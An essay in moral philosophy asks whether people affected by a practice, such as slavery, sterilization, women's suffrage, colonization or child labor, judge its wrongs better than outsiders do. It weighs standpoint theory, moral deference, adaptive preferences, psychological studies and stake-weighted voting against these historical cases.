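If practice explains the difference between Peter and the women, people with different experience should disagree more about subtle cases than about blatant ones. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports this pattern in how participants judged people taking up another group's culture. Black and white participants saw similar harm in an overt example involving "culture parties," but white participants saw less harm in an ambiguous example involving literature. The pattern fits Jones's account, but the researchers measured only how much harm people perceived, so the study doesn't show whether Black participants noticed harm that white participants missed or saw harm where there was little.

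Experience can also lead people to expect a wrong and see it where there is none. Chamberlain considers a version of the story in which the women repeatedly accuse only non-white men of sexism or sexual harassment. Because a common racist stereotype portrays such men as sexually predatory, he suggests that Peter should perhaps suspend belief and investigate further. The women would still know more than Peter about sexism, but they could also be racially prejudiced.

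### Does marginalization add anything?

Feminist philosophers developed standpoint theory, whose central claim is stronger than Borman's or Jones's. Its supporters hold that people with little power can have an advantage, called epistemic privilege, in knowing about their society. Many add that people gain this advantage by reflecting on their position, often with others who share it, rather than automatically.

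Savannah Pearlman and Elizabeth Williams applied a similar idea to moral testimony in 2022. They define a marginalized group as one that faces oppression from individuals, institutions and the structure of society. Like Chamberlain, they think outsiders should defer to members of such a group about their experience of oppression unless there are good reasons not to.

Chamberlain argues that affected people can be better judges because harms accumulate. The effect of a small act on someone often depends on what else happens to that person. A free man who can't get a boiled egg is mildly annoyed, but a prisoner who can't get one for years, on top of many other deprivations, may find it humiliating. An outsider who has never lived with those other deprivations can hardly imagine how the small act feels to the prisoner, so he is badly placed to judge whether it is unjust, or how unjust.

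Borman and Jones both deny that marginalization by itself gives anyone this advantage. Jones thinks richer experience of a problem is enough to explain why some people judge it better, and she sees no reason to think that marginalized people are generally best placed to understand society. Chamberlain answers that nearly all of Borman's examples involve people who face racism, sexism, ageism or prejudice against disability. But Borman chose those examples, so they don't show that people outside such groups lack comparable advantages. A farmer, for instance, may know better than a city official what a new water rule would do to a farm.

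The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Chamberlain claims that marginalized people are much better placed than others to learn the moral truth about their situation, not that they always know it or that others can't learn it. Jones's account could include the experience of accumulated harm that Chamberlain describes without any special theory about the powerless.

This point also concerns the size of a harm, and people often disagree about something else, such as whether someone was treated fairly. In the dispute between the men who lost jobs and the women who took them, Chamberlain trusts the women partly because the men's loss is unlikely to come on top of a range of related injustices. That is a reason to think the men are suffering less than women whom employers shut out. But whether an employer treated a particular man fairly depends on how the employer chose, and nobody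 learns that from being a man or a woman.

Deferring to the more marginalized side also requires knowing which side that is. Smyth (2020), in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, contrasts people who oppose migration because they think migrants are inferior with people who say migrants take jobs from the poorest citizens. The second group appeals to concern for the badly off, even if it is wrong about the effects of migration. Poor citizens and migrants can both claim to be near the bottom of society, and a listener who tried to rank them would have to make for himself some of the judgments he hoped to take from them.

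Chamberlain grants that outsiders can easily understand much of what was wrong with an extreme practice such as chattel slavery. This is true today but was much less true three centuries ago, when few people thought slavery wrong, even though many of those who profited from it had seen its effects for themselves.

### Bias among people who benefit

John Newton made his living from the slave trade. He was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the work, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. He knew what happened to the captives, but he came to look back on the trade with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Anderson uses his life to introduce her account of how people change their minds about a practice that benefits them.

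Her explanation, drawn from the philosopher John Dewey, is that people with unaccountable power find it very hard to tell what is right from what they want. Tam describes how this happens in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*. When a moral principle conflicts with something powerful people want, they tend to adjust the facts or the principle until it requires less of them, often without realizing it. The mistake persists because the people they harm can't hold them accountable for the result.

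The Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment philosopher, shows how the bias can affect even an abolitionist. He accepted that slavery violated human rights, but he imagined that freed slaves would take revenge on their owners and that the colonies would collapse. He therefore proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most slaves in bondage for decades while their masters prepared them for freedom. Yet he thought women should have equal rights immediately. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson takes this difference as a sign of bias. Condorcet could have replied that the two reforms carried different risks, but he gave the slaveholders' losses a great deal of weight and was willing to make the slaves wait for freedom. Most Latin American countries later adopted gradual schemes too, which spared owners from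 sudden bankruptcy.

White observers also misread what happened after emancipation, taking shorter working hours and falling production as signs that freed people were unfit for freedom. As Tam summarizes Anderson's reply, freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. White republicans praised men who worked for themselves but called freedmen lazy when they tried to do so.

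In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) thinks argument alone seldom corrects such bias, and concludes that appeals to principles such as the Golden Rule largely failed to move the defenders of American slavery. She recommends contention, meaning practical resistance as well as argument by the people at the bottom. Strikes, escapes and protests make a complaint harder for the powerful to ignore, and they also provide evidence about how people judge their own conditions. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves were better off than northern wage workers. Anderson replies that a steady stream of slaves escaped north, while no such stream of free workers went south to ask for enslavement. Most slaves never escaped, but that doesn't weaken the comparison much, because escaping was dangerous and a free worker could have traveled south safely.

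Affected people also corrected their allies' moral conclusions. Tam reports Anderson's view that white abolitionists tended to describe slavery as cruelty and material deprivation, which called for sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists demanded full political and legal rights. A law against cruelty might have been enough if slavery was wrong only because owners were cruel, but it would not have given enslaved people equal standing with their owners. For that, they needed rights that even a kind owner could not take away.

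Some psychological evidence supports the claim about bias. Nelson describes an experiment in which participants first did an exercise that reassured them they were good and moral people. Afterward, white participants were more willing to see racism in various events, and the difference between Black and white participants shrank or disappeared. This suggests that white participants had been partly protecting their self-image. The experiment doesn't show how much racism the events involved.

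Anderson draws her general rule from several cases, including the end of American slavery. She compares what happened after slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and also relies on the British campaign against the slave trade and the American civil rights movement. But the slavery cases influenced one another, so they are not fully independent. She also chose movements whose results nearly everyone now approves of. A better test would include movements in which subordinated people pressed a claim that later generations rejected.

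Tam objects to Anderson's use of the British case. Most people in the movement that led Parliament to outlaw the slave trade in 1807 were white Britons, including its founders, the signers of its petitions and the consumers who boycotted sugar. Enslaved people in the colonies did not take part equally or directly. Tam adds that many Britons already recognized the trade as evil but thought national prosperity required it, and that campaigners succeeded by persuading them it disgraced Britain. A few former slaves did campaign in Britain, most famously Olaudah Equiano, who published his life story in 1789. Even so, Tam seems right that slaves and slave traders did not debate on anything like equal terms.

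Legislatures have passed laws to protect animals and young children, who can't organize a movement, so contention by the victims can't be necessary for every moral improvement. A weaker version of Anderson's claim still holds. People who benefit from a practice without answering for it are likely to judge it too kindly, and challenges from the people it harms reduce that error. She compares such challenges to blinding in a drug trial, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. Blinding removes one known source of error but doesn't guarantee a true result.

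Subordinated people may also be biased in their own favor. But people who can't enforce a demand have to persuade others and face their objections, which helps check that bias. This protection disappears if the group or its leaders later gain the power to impose what they want.

### Trusting a verdict one doesn't understand

Even if affected people tend to judge a practice better than others do, it doesn't follow that others should adopt their verdicts on trust. Many philosophers are uneasy about such moral deference. Some doubt that a listener can identify a moral expert. A patient can ask about a surgeon's training and results, but there is no agreed record of who has been right about justice. Others think deference is bad for the listener's character, or that it leaves out something important even when the verdict is true.

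Alison Hills, whose account Chamberlain adopts, argues that someone who relies on moral testimony lacks understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case. If Peter believes his flatmates, he may know that the three men are sexist, but he can do very little of this. Hills thinks this matters because an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the right reasons. She accepts, however, that knowledge without understanding is better than having neither.

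Chamberlain replies that deference often leads to understanding. Peter is more likely to learn why the men's behavior is sexist if he first accepts that it is and then pays attention. In some cases nobody can supply the reasons at the start. Before women had the term "sexual harassment," many of them felt that something was wrong at work but couldn't say what. They developed the idea by talking with other women, who trusted from the beginning that there was something to explain. Those conversations would have ended quickly if the other women had demanded a full argument first.

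Chamberlain disagrees here with Pearlman and Williams, who think marginalized people can generally give reasons for their moral testimony but shouldn't have to explain themselves to every outsider who asks. He doubts that most people, marginalized or not, can easily explain their moral feelings. He cites studies by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned strange acts that were offensive but harmless. They couldn't say why the acts were wrong, but many refused to change their minds.

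Haidt's studies show that people often hold moral views they can't defend, so a victim's inability to explain a judgment is not good evidence that it is mistaken. But the studies don't support the idea that unexplained feelings are reliable. A man in 1900 who felt that women shouldn't vote, but couldn't say why, was in the same position as Haidt's participants. Distinguishing an insight that people can't yet put into words from a prejudice they can't defend requires other evidence, such as the speaker's experience with similar cases.

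Chamberlain wants philosophers to begin from trust and then critically examine everybody's beliefs, including their own, together with the people concerned. This is sensible advice when mistaken trust does little harm. If a prison wrongly believes a complaint about eggs, it buys some eggs it didn't need. Peter's decision is more serious, because three men could lose their home, and he should hear from them before acting. It also helps to separate a complaint from a proposed remedy, because a listener can readily accept that something has gone wrong while still asking whether the speaker's solution would fix it.

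### Who is in the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò argues in his essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) and his book *Elite Capture* (2022) that deferring to members of a marginalized group can increase the influence of its best-placed members while the worst-off remain unheard. People who decide to listen to such a group usually turn to members who are already in their university, newsroom or committee. Schools, employers and prisons influence who gets there, so these members tend to have more education, money or freedom than most of the group.

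Táíwò also doubts that suffering reliably gives people insight. Oppression can do so, especially when people work through it together, but it can also leave them frightened, exhausted or absorbed in their own pain. And he worries that deference lets listeners avoid responsibility. If a committee adopts a member's opinion because of who she is, it makes her answerable for a decision it should have examined itself.

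He prefers what he calls constructive politics, in which people build institutions that find things out and get things done. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents complained about their drinking water after the city changed its source in 2014. Officials told them it was safe, but the residents worked with outside scientists to test the water and prove that it contained lead. Respectful agreement from a few officials would have helped them much less than the test results did.

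The elite capture argument is mainly about sampling, and it leaves the case for the value of experience largely intact. If a few educated members of a group are unrepresentative, the remedy is to look for the others, but they can be hard to reach. Chamberlain, for example, met only prisoners who were taking his philosophy course. He also cites Michael Ray, who writes from prison and argues that prisoners often have to interpret their lives using ideas that serve the people in charge. If Ray is right, even a representative group of prisoners could give a visitor an account that the institution had shaped.

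### Preferences formed under narrow options

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill answered defenders of men's authority who said that women accepted it willingly. He replied that many did not, as their writings and petitions for the vote showed, and gave reasons for discounting the apparent consent of the rest. A wife who complained about her husband usually had to go home with him, and he might treat her worse for it. Girls also learned from their earliest years that a good woman submits and lives for others. Finally, Mill thought that people under a long-established power complain about its abuse before they question the power itself.

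Mill's reasons affect wives' testimony in different ways. A wife who is afraid of her husband may hide her wish for independence, but someone can learn of it by asking her in private, where it is safe to answer. A wife whose upbringing has taught her not to want independence will say even in private that she doesn't want it, and she will mean it. She has an adaptive preference, and it is hard to know how much her honest answer should count.

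Jon Elster gave the standard account of the mechanism in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an "adaptive preference": a person stops wanting something because it is out of reach, without choosing to change and usually without noticing. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to enjoy what one has, and from learning. Someone who prefers the city after living in both the city and the country has learned something, and is likely to keep that preference wherever she lives. If her preference switches each time she moves, it is probably adapting to her circumstances.

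This is one way women could have become content with the suffrage law in force, both before and after 1920. If people's preferences change to match the law, surveying them can't help anyone choose between two laws, because respondents will favor whichever one they already have.

But many adaptive preferences are harmless. A man who stops wanting to be a concert pianist after years of failed auditions has adjusted to the facts. Elster's account also fits some deprived people badly. It describes people who, like the fox with the grapes, stop wanting what they can't get, but a person who has been poor since birth may never have wanted what she lacks.

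Martha Nussbaum addressed both difficulties in *Women and Human Development* (2000) by setting a standard for a decent life, a list of central capabilities that every person should have, including being healthy, being safe from assault and taking part in politics. In one of her examples, severely malnourished women in a dry region of southern India had apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government program taught them that it was bad for them. Their earlier lack of anger was a poor guide to their health because they had little to compare their condition with. Nussbaum asks governments to provide each capability and let individuals decide whether to use it, so a woman who has enough food may still fast, and one who has the right to vote may choose not to.

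One objection to relying on a list of capabilities is that someone has to decide what it includes. Nussbaum defends her list as one that people with different religions and ways of life could endorse, and she treats it as open to revision. But a critic who uses it to overrule a woman's stated wishes still needs to explain why his judgment about her life is better than hers.

Serene Khader examines this risk more closely in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She considers a preference suspect when it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give it up under better conditions. Khader denies that people with such preferences are generally incapable of deciding for themselves. A woman who eats last and least may believe that she deserves as much as her husband but have concluded that a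 quarrel over food would hurt her more than hunger does. Outsiders who see only a damaged sense of worth will misunderstand her and probably offer the wrong help. Khader therefore wants outsiders to treat a suspect preference as a reason to talk with the person about what she values and what is stopping her.

### When discounting is fair

The idea of adaptive preference is easy to abuse. Suppose a reformer treats all women who support him as reliable witnesses and dismisses all who oppose him as products of their upbringing. Then no woman's testimony could count against him. California officials treated families this way when they recorded their objections to sterilization as failures to understand. A critic who discounts affected people on no better grounds commits a testimonial injustice, even if he thinks he is on their side.

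A fair critic would have to meet four conditions before discounting somebody's acceptance of a practice:

1. He can name the particular option or fact that the person lacks. "Society has shaped her" is too vague, since society has shaped him too.
2. He has evidence, apart from her disagreement with him, that this lack explains her view. For example, similar people may have changed their minds once they had the option, or she may speak differently in private.
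3. He applies the same standard to testimony that supports him, including testimony from people whose comfortable lives may have shaped their views.
4. He has told her about his doubt, if he can reach her, and has taken her answer seriously.

For example, if a woman says she wants to wear a headscarf but her family would beat her for going without one, her statement is weak evidence of what she would choose in safety. If her sisters go without one and nobody punishes them, a critic has much less reason to doubt her. He would have to point to something other than safety that she lacks, and her disagreement with him is not enough.

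Showing that a woman's stated acceptance of the headscarf is unreliable doesn't show that she wants a ban. A ban would remove an option from women who do want to wear the headscarf, whereas protection from violent relatives would give her an option she lacks. The better response to an adaptive preference is usually to widen the person's choices and see what she does.

This kind of suspicion applies mainly to people's acceptance of a practice. If someone was brought up to accept a practice, her complaint about it is stronger evidence than her contentment would have been. The same was true when a frightened slave complained about a master.

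### Do affected people perceive more accurately?

Most of these arguments rest on examples. Direct tests are rare because they require an independent way to know who is right. Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013), in *The Marley Hypothesis*, used questions about history for this purpose. They suggested that white Americans see less racism today partly because they know less about past racism.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism* reports that researchers gave 199 white and 74 Black college students a list of statements about past racism. Some statements described documented incidents, and others described plausible incidents the researchers had made up. One invented item in Nelson's version was that a man named Paul Ferguson was shot outside his Alabama home for trying to integrate professional football. Students marked each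 statement true or false and rated how much racism explained various present-day events.

The invented items separate knowledge from suspicion. If Black students believed any allegation of racism, they would recognize more of the real incidents but would also accept more of the false ones. Nelson gives the detailed figures in her dissertation, which used a slightly larger sample of 230 white and 79 Black students. She counted only answers that students gave with at least moderate confidence.

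| Statements that students called true | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents of racism | 75% | 50% |
| Invented incidents of racism | 30% | 31% |
| Real positive events in Black history | 64% | 25% |
| Invented positive events in Black history | 19% | 15% |

The Black students recognized many more of the real incidents and were no more likely to accept the invented ones. Nelson combined the two rates into a standard measure of how well a person can tell true from false:

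d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of real incidents that a student called true, F is the share of invented incidents that the student called true, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means the student couldn't tell real incidents from invented ones. For racist incidents, the average score was 1.44 among Black students and 0.62 among white students.

This is good evidence against the idea that the Black students merely had a habit of suspecting racism, but weaker evidence about why they knew more. The published study drew its Black participants from two historically Black universities and its white participants from one university in the Midwest. Nelson notes that many historically Black colleges require courses in African American studies, and that Black parents and media are more likely to pass on accounts of past racism. The gap in knowledge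 in her sample was even larger for positive events, such as inventions by Black Americans, than for racism. This suggests that the Black students had learned more Black history in general, which does not require having suffered discrimination.

Historical knowledge also explained only part of the disagreement about the present. In Nelson's statistical model, the link between a student's race and the amount of systemic racism that the student perceived had a strength of 0.53. It fell to 0.43 once she took knowledge of past racism into account:

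(0.53 − 0.43) / 0.53 = 0.19

Knowledge therefore accounted for about a fifth of the link. Identity mattered as well. Black students who took more pride in their racial group tended to see more systemic racism, while white students who took more pride in theirs tended to see less. The researchers also had no established answers against which to check judgments about present-day events. One item asked whether racism was behind the decision by universities in California and Texas to end affirmative action, which historical records can't settle the way they can settle whether an assassination took place.

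Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. *Ignoring history, denying racism* (Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white students at the same racially diverse university, which removes the most obvious problem with the original design. White students again knew less about past racism, and this difference helped explain why they saw less systemic racism. But *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (Strickhouser and colleagues, 2018) reported two replications at a different kind of institution in another region. Neither replication showed a significant gap in knowledge, and the difference was far smaller than in the earlier work.

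Ethan Zell, a psychologist who worked on those replications, told PsyPost (*Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism*, 2022) that earlier research suggests white people's knowledge of past racism varies by region and context. If this variation explains the mixed results, Black Americans' advantage on such tests depends heavily on what white people around them have learned, and it may be small where white students have learned the same history.

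Outsiders can acquire at least some of the knowledge. Nelson describes an earlier experiment in which white participants read about the FBI's illegal intimidation of Black leaders and about the Tuskegee study, where government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. They then found a new story about a conspiracy against Black Americans more plausible than did participants who had read about unrelated scandals or nothing. In a second study by Bonam and colleagues, people who learned how US housing policy had treated Black Americans acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group did. *On the Intentionality of Cultural Products* similarly reports that the kind of Black history display people saw changed how much racism they perceived.

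All three experiments measured how much racism people perceived, but not how accurately they perceived it. A reader who has just learned about Tuskegee has reason to find another medical conspiracy more plausible, but he might also believe a false allegation that he would previously have rejected. The original study could separate these effects for historical events because it included invented events. An equally good test for present-day discrimination would need cases in which investigators had established whether discrimination took place, and would compare how often each group recognized it and how often each saw it where there was none.

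In two studies with 463 participants, reported in *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022), Zell and his colleagues also found that white Republicans knew less about past racism than white Democrats and perceived less of it in the present. These participants differed in what they knew even though none had experienced being Black in America. A researcher who wants informed judges of historical racism can test people's knowledge of it directly instead of inferring it from their race.

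## Would giving more weight to the affected have led to the right answer?

Affected people often know things about a practice that others miss, so a society might make better moral decisions by giving their views extra weight. One way to find out is to apply that idea to old disputes and compare the results with the yardstick, the moral judgment that most people share today. Three rules are worth comparing:

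- **Equal counting:** everyone in the society counts once.
- **Affected-only counting:** everyone whose life the decision directly changes counts once, and nobody else counts.
- **Stake weighting:** each person counts in proportion to how much the decision changes his or her life.

Affected-only counting is not the same as counting only the victims, since slaveholders are affected people too.

### Stake weighting in democratic theory

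Philosophers usually discuss these rules as ways of distributing power. The all-affected principle is that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, endorsed the principle even though it seems to imply that everyone in the world should have a vote, since almost any decision might affect almost anyone. That would give a person who might lose a few cents the same vote as a person who might lose her freedom.

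Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid this result in *Democracy and Proportionality* by making power proportional to stakes. They define a person's stake as how much the choice affects that person's chances of a flourishing life, not how much money is involved or how strongly the person feels. Equal votes are a special case of their principle, suited to general elections because citizens have roughly similar stakes in them. They point out that many institutions already depart from equality, as when towns decide local matters without asking the whole nation and individuals decide for themselves where to live and what to believe.

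Supporters of weighting votes by stakes argue that it shows people more respect than equal voting does, because equal votes can let people who hardly care outvote someone with a great deal to lose. They also argue that it gives people more control over their own lives. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) illustrates this with three voters and three proposals, each of which would help one voter enormously and slightly annoy the other two. With equal votes, every proposal loses by two to one. If a vote instead counts for 5 when the proposal matters enormously to the voter and for 1 when it matters slightly, each proposal passes by 5 to 2, and all three voters get what they care about most.

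Brighouse and Fleurbaey's other argument is that stake weighting can pick the best outcome. Let I<sub>i</sub>(x) stand for how well person i's life goes under option x, and let f convert this into a score. A society can choose f so that a gain counts for more when it goes to somebody badly off. In a choice between x and y, person i's vote has the weight

w<sub>i</sub> = |f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) − f(I<sub>i</sub>(y))|

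If every voter chooses the option that is better for them, the votes for x add up to the total that people would gain from x, and the votes for y add up to the total that others would lose. So x wins exactly when its total score is higher than y's.

The proof assumes that people vote for their own interests and that somebody has measured those interests correctly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that a theory of justice should supply the measurements. This makes the rule much less useful for people who disagree about justice. An abolitionist and a proslavery politician would have assigned different weights, and each might have concluded that the rule favored his own side.

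Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we can know how much a decision affects someone without knowing which option they favor. For example, a doctor may know that an operation will transform a patient's life without knowing whether the patient wants it. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who could measure the stakes would already know the answer and would not need a vote.

In 2014, Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a different weighting, in which everyone would get the same total voting power and could divide it among the decisions that affect them. They feared that if votes were proportional to interests, people with more property would get more votes. Angell and Huseby answer that wealth is only one kind of interest, and that a poor community's interest in keeping a site central to its way of life can outweigh a billionaire's interest in an investment. The fixed total would also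 disadvantage people affected by many laws. An enslaved woman had a large stake in the laws on marriage, movement, work and education, and she would have had to spread the same voting power as everyone else over all of them.

### Abolition, sterilization and suffrage

The table applies the rules to one decision from each of the main histories. Most of these votes never took place, so several entries are estimates.

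| Decision | People directly affected | Equal counting | Affected-only counting | Stake weighting | View widely shared today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish slavery in the United States, 1860 | Enslaved people; slaveholders and their families | Probably no | Yes | Yes, unless money is the measure | Yes |
| Allow compulsory sterilization in California, about 1930 | Patients; their relatives | Probably yes | Yes on the survey available then; otherwise unclear | No, if each operation is a separate decision | No |
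| Let Massachusetts women vote in town and city elections, 1895 | Women; men who already voted | No | No | Yes, if a woman's vote counts about five times a man's | Yes |

The 1860 census counted about 3.95 million enslaved people, or one American in eight, and about 394,000 slaveholders. Even if all the enslaved people had supported abolition and their views had counted equally, a majority would have required the support of about 43% of free Americans. That many probably did not support it, since even the Republican Party promised only to stop slavery from spreading, not to end it where it existed. But the result depends on whom one counts. An equal count within South Carolina, the state most determined to keep slavery, would probably have ended it there, because enslaved people were 57% of the population.

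Counting only the affected gives a clearer answer. Enslaved people outnumbered slaveholders ten to one, and the ratio would still have been two to one if every slaveholder had four relatives on his side. Nobody could poll enslaved people, but northerners could have inferred what most of them wanted from fugitives' testimony and the risks people took to escape.

Stake weighting strengthens this result, provided that stakes are not measured in money. An owner of ten people could cite their market price, while an enslaved person usually owned nothing and could have offered nothing for her freedom. If votes had been weighted by dollars, the slaveholders would have won easily. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's broader measure of a flourishing life avoids this absurdity.

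Counting everyone's views equally would probably have favored sterilization laws, judging by how many legislatures passed them. If only the views of affected people counted, the result would have depended on whose evidence reached the public. The best-known evidence of what patients thought was Gosney and Popenoe's survey, which reported few regrets. Objections from patients and their families were mostly in official files, where few outsiders would see them. A fair-minded reader in 1930 who gave patients' views great weight could therefore have concluded that the laws were acceptable.

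Stake weighting does better here because it can treat each operation as a separate decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that a person is normally the only one with a stake in what happens to their body, so the patient should decide. A patient who wanted the operation could still have it, and it would not matter if most other patients were content.

For suffrage, equal counting and affected-only counting come to much the same thing, because the reform also affected men by diluting their votes. In the 1895 referendum, yes led by 21,343 among the women who voted, but no led by 100,006 among the men. Each woman's vote would therefore have had to count nearly five times as much as a man's for the reform to pass:

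100,006 / 21,343 = 4.7

Whether women had five times as much at stake depends on what one measures. If everyone qualified had voted in town and city elections, each man would have lost about half of his share of the total vote under the reform, and each woman would have gained almost exactly as much as each man lost. Measured this way, the stakes were equal and the reform fails. Angell and Huseby think that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, in which case going from no vote to one matters much more than going from a full share to half. That seems right, but it is also close to what the suffragists were trying to prove.

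Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that an equal vote sometimes approximates a weighted one because people with little at stake stay at home. That is a poor explanation of the women's low turnout in 1895, because the opponents had asked their followers to stay away.

### Free Black Philadelphians and African colonization

In 1816 Robert Finley, a white minister, was planning the American Colonization Society, which would settle free Black Americans in Africa. He wrote to Paul Cuffe, a Quaker shipping merchant of African and Native American descent who had recently taken 38 colonists to Sierra Leone. Cuffe believed that Black people would never receive the full benefits of citizenship in the United States, and was enthusiastic about the plan. The Society then asked Cuffe's friend James Forten, a prosperous Black sailmaker, to help it recruit in Philadelphia.

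According to PBS's *Forten letter to Cuffe*, almost 3,000 Black men filled Bethel Church in January 1817 to discuss the plan. Three leading Black ministers, Richard Allen, Absalom Jones and John Gloucester, spoke for emigration. Forten asked those in favor to say "yea," and nobody did. When he asked for those opposed, the answer was so loud that it seemed "as it would bring down the walls of the building." The men resolved never to separate themselves voluntarily from the slaves, whom they called "our brethren." They also formed a committee to oppose the Society, which Forten chaired and the three ministers joined.

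The crowd had good reasons for its vote. Forten told Cuffe that people thought slaveholders wanted free Black people gone "so as to make their property more secure." BlackPast's *African America's First Protest Meeting* adds that the men feared the authorities would force all free Black people to leave. It puts the turnout at nearly the city's entire Black male population. The community protested again in August with Forten and Perrott's *Address to the Humane and Benevolent Inhabitants*, written to white Philadelphians.

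Counting only the views of affected people gives a result here that most people would now accept, since few would defend a plan to remove free Americans because of their race. But asking only prominent Black Philadelphians would have given the opposite result. The Museum of the American Revolution's *Freedom's Prophet* describes the meeting as a rebuke to leaders who had embraced colonization without consulting the community. Those leaders were also affected, so the case shows how much a listener can learn by asking more of the people affected.

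The unanimous "no" did not capture everyone's views. PBS reports that Forten still privately believed in colonization, yet he wrote to Cuffe that not one soul had been in favor of going to Africa. If the man who ran the vote was hiding his own opinion, others in the crowd may have been too. A secret ballot would probably have revealed some supporters, though it is hard to believe they would have come close to a majority. The vote also counted only men, so women's views are missing.

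Black communities elsewhere had different opinions. In 1789 the African Union Society of Newport, Rhode Island, wrote to Philadelphia's Free African Society urging it to support resettlement in Africa, but the Philadelphians politely declined. The letter's twelve signers identified themselves as all of Newport's Black property owners, according to Miami University's *1789 Epistle of the African Union Society* (2026). A few days after the Bethel meeting, a group of free Black people in Richmond, Virginia, resolved that colonization would benefit many of their people. But their resolution, which PBS reprints, asked Congress for land on the Missouri River because they preferred "the most remote corner of the land of our nativity" to exile.

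The Richmond group lived in a slave state and said it was meeting "under the sanction of authority." Praise for a plan that powerful white men supported was safe, so it is weak evidence of what the group believed. Its preference for staying in America is more informative, because it contradicted the Society's main proposal. According to PBS, Allen later promoted a Black colony in Canada, which suggests that opponents objected to this particular scheme more than to emigration itself.

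If the Philadelphians were right that removing free Black people would strengthen slavery, the plan affected enslaved people too. Enslaved people had no vote at Bethel, and the free men spoke for them. The free men's claim to do so is credible because they were turning down something that some of them might have wanted for themselves. Outsiders could also check their political prediction, that removal would strengthen slavery, against what the Society's southern members said and did.

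### Working children in Chicago

In 1909 Helen Todd, a factory inspector in Chicago, asked 500 working children whether they would rather go to school or work in a factory if their fathers had good jobs and they didn't have to work. Pritchett reports in *Seeing a child like a state* that 412 of them, or 82%, chose the factory. One of them, a fourteen-year-old girl who lacquered canes in a hot attic that smelled of turpentine, told Todd that "factories ain't no cinch, but schools is worst."

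Nearly everyone now thinks these children should have been in school. Counting only the views of those affected therefore gives the wrong answer if only the children count as affected. Giving more weight to people with more at stake doesn't help, because most of those with the greatest stake preferred the factory.

Todd's question asked the children to imagine that their families didn't need the money, so poverty alone can't explain the result. Some children may have forgotten this condition, though. In the answers that the University of Maryland reprints, one child mentioned buying shoes for the baby and another said people at home were good to you when you earned money. Children may also have found it awkward to complain about the factory to an inspector whose report could make them lose their jobs.

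Most of the quoted answers were complaints about school. Teachers hit children for whispering, being late or losing their page. Other pupils called them "Dago" and "Christ-killer." One child said you never understood what they told you in school, but in a factory you could learn right away. Todd (1913), in *Why Children Work*, thought a Polish or Lithuanian child who sat through lessons he couldn't follow felt like a failure, and that a job in a paper-box factory gave him back his self-respect.

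The children could describe both places from experience, and adults should have believed their accounts of being hit. The children were much less able to judge what factory work would do to them over twenty years. *Truancy and Non-Attendance in the Chicago Schools* described working children as undersized, deformed and prone to tuberculosis. Its author was campaigning against child labor and may have picked the worst cases, but a child who felt well at fourteen could not have refuted it from experience.

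The parents could be just as mistaken. Todd met a Swedish father who had his son working from 6:30 in the morning until 6 in the evening, six days a week, at dangerous machinery in a dusty lumber mill. He told her that work hurt nobody, since he had worked from childhood and had never been sick a day. He had gone hungry and slept in a barn as a boy, and he was proud to have found his son an indoor job. Todd made him take the boy to a doctor, who diagnosed tuberculosis. She wrote condescendingly about the father's "peasant mind," but she was right to want a medical examination. The diagnosis shows that the father's confidence was misplaced, though it doesn't prove that the mill caused the disease.

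The children in Todd's survey were choosing between the factory and the only schools they knew. Pritchett, writing mainly about schools in modern India, thinks that children who want to leave such schools are judging them correctly, and that governments are wrong to force them back. If he is right, the 412 children gave good evidence that Chicago needed better schools. A reformer could have accepted all their complaints and still wanted to keep them out of the factory.

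Some working children did complain about their jobs. *History of child labor in the United States* (Schuman, 2017) recounts the testimony that Camella Teoli, a fourteen-year-old mill worker from Lawrence, Massachusetts, gave to Congress in March 1912. A new law had cut the maximum week for women and children from 56 hours to 54, and the owners had responded by speeding up the machines. Workers could report the speedup at once, while a legislator who read only the law would have thought their work had become easier.

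### Women for and against Prohibition

National Prohibition began in 1920. Many of its supporters saw it as a way to protect women and children from men's drinking, and many Americans assumed that women overwhelmingly supported it. In 1926 Mrs. Henry W. Peabody, president of the Women's National Committee for Law Enforcement, told a Senate committee that her organization represented "the home, the school, the church" and wanted no change to the Eighteenth Amendment. The organization, a federation of Protestant women's groups, claimed at least 12 million followers, according to Ohio State University's *Women's National Committee for Law Enforcement*.

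Pauline Sabin, a wealthy New York Republican, at first supported Prohibition for the sake of her two sons. According to Time's *Ladies at Roslyn*, she decided to organize against it when she heard Ella Boole, a temperance leader, speak at a 1928 congressional hearing. In 1929 Sabin resigned from her party post, and fifty women from 17 states met in Chicago to found the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform. Time reported that they hoped to enroll five million women. They had well over a million by repeal in 1933, according to National Geographic (2020).

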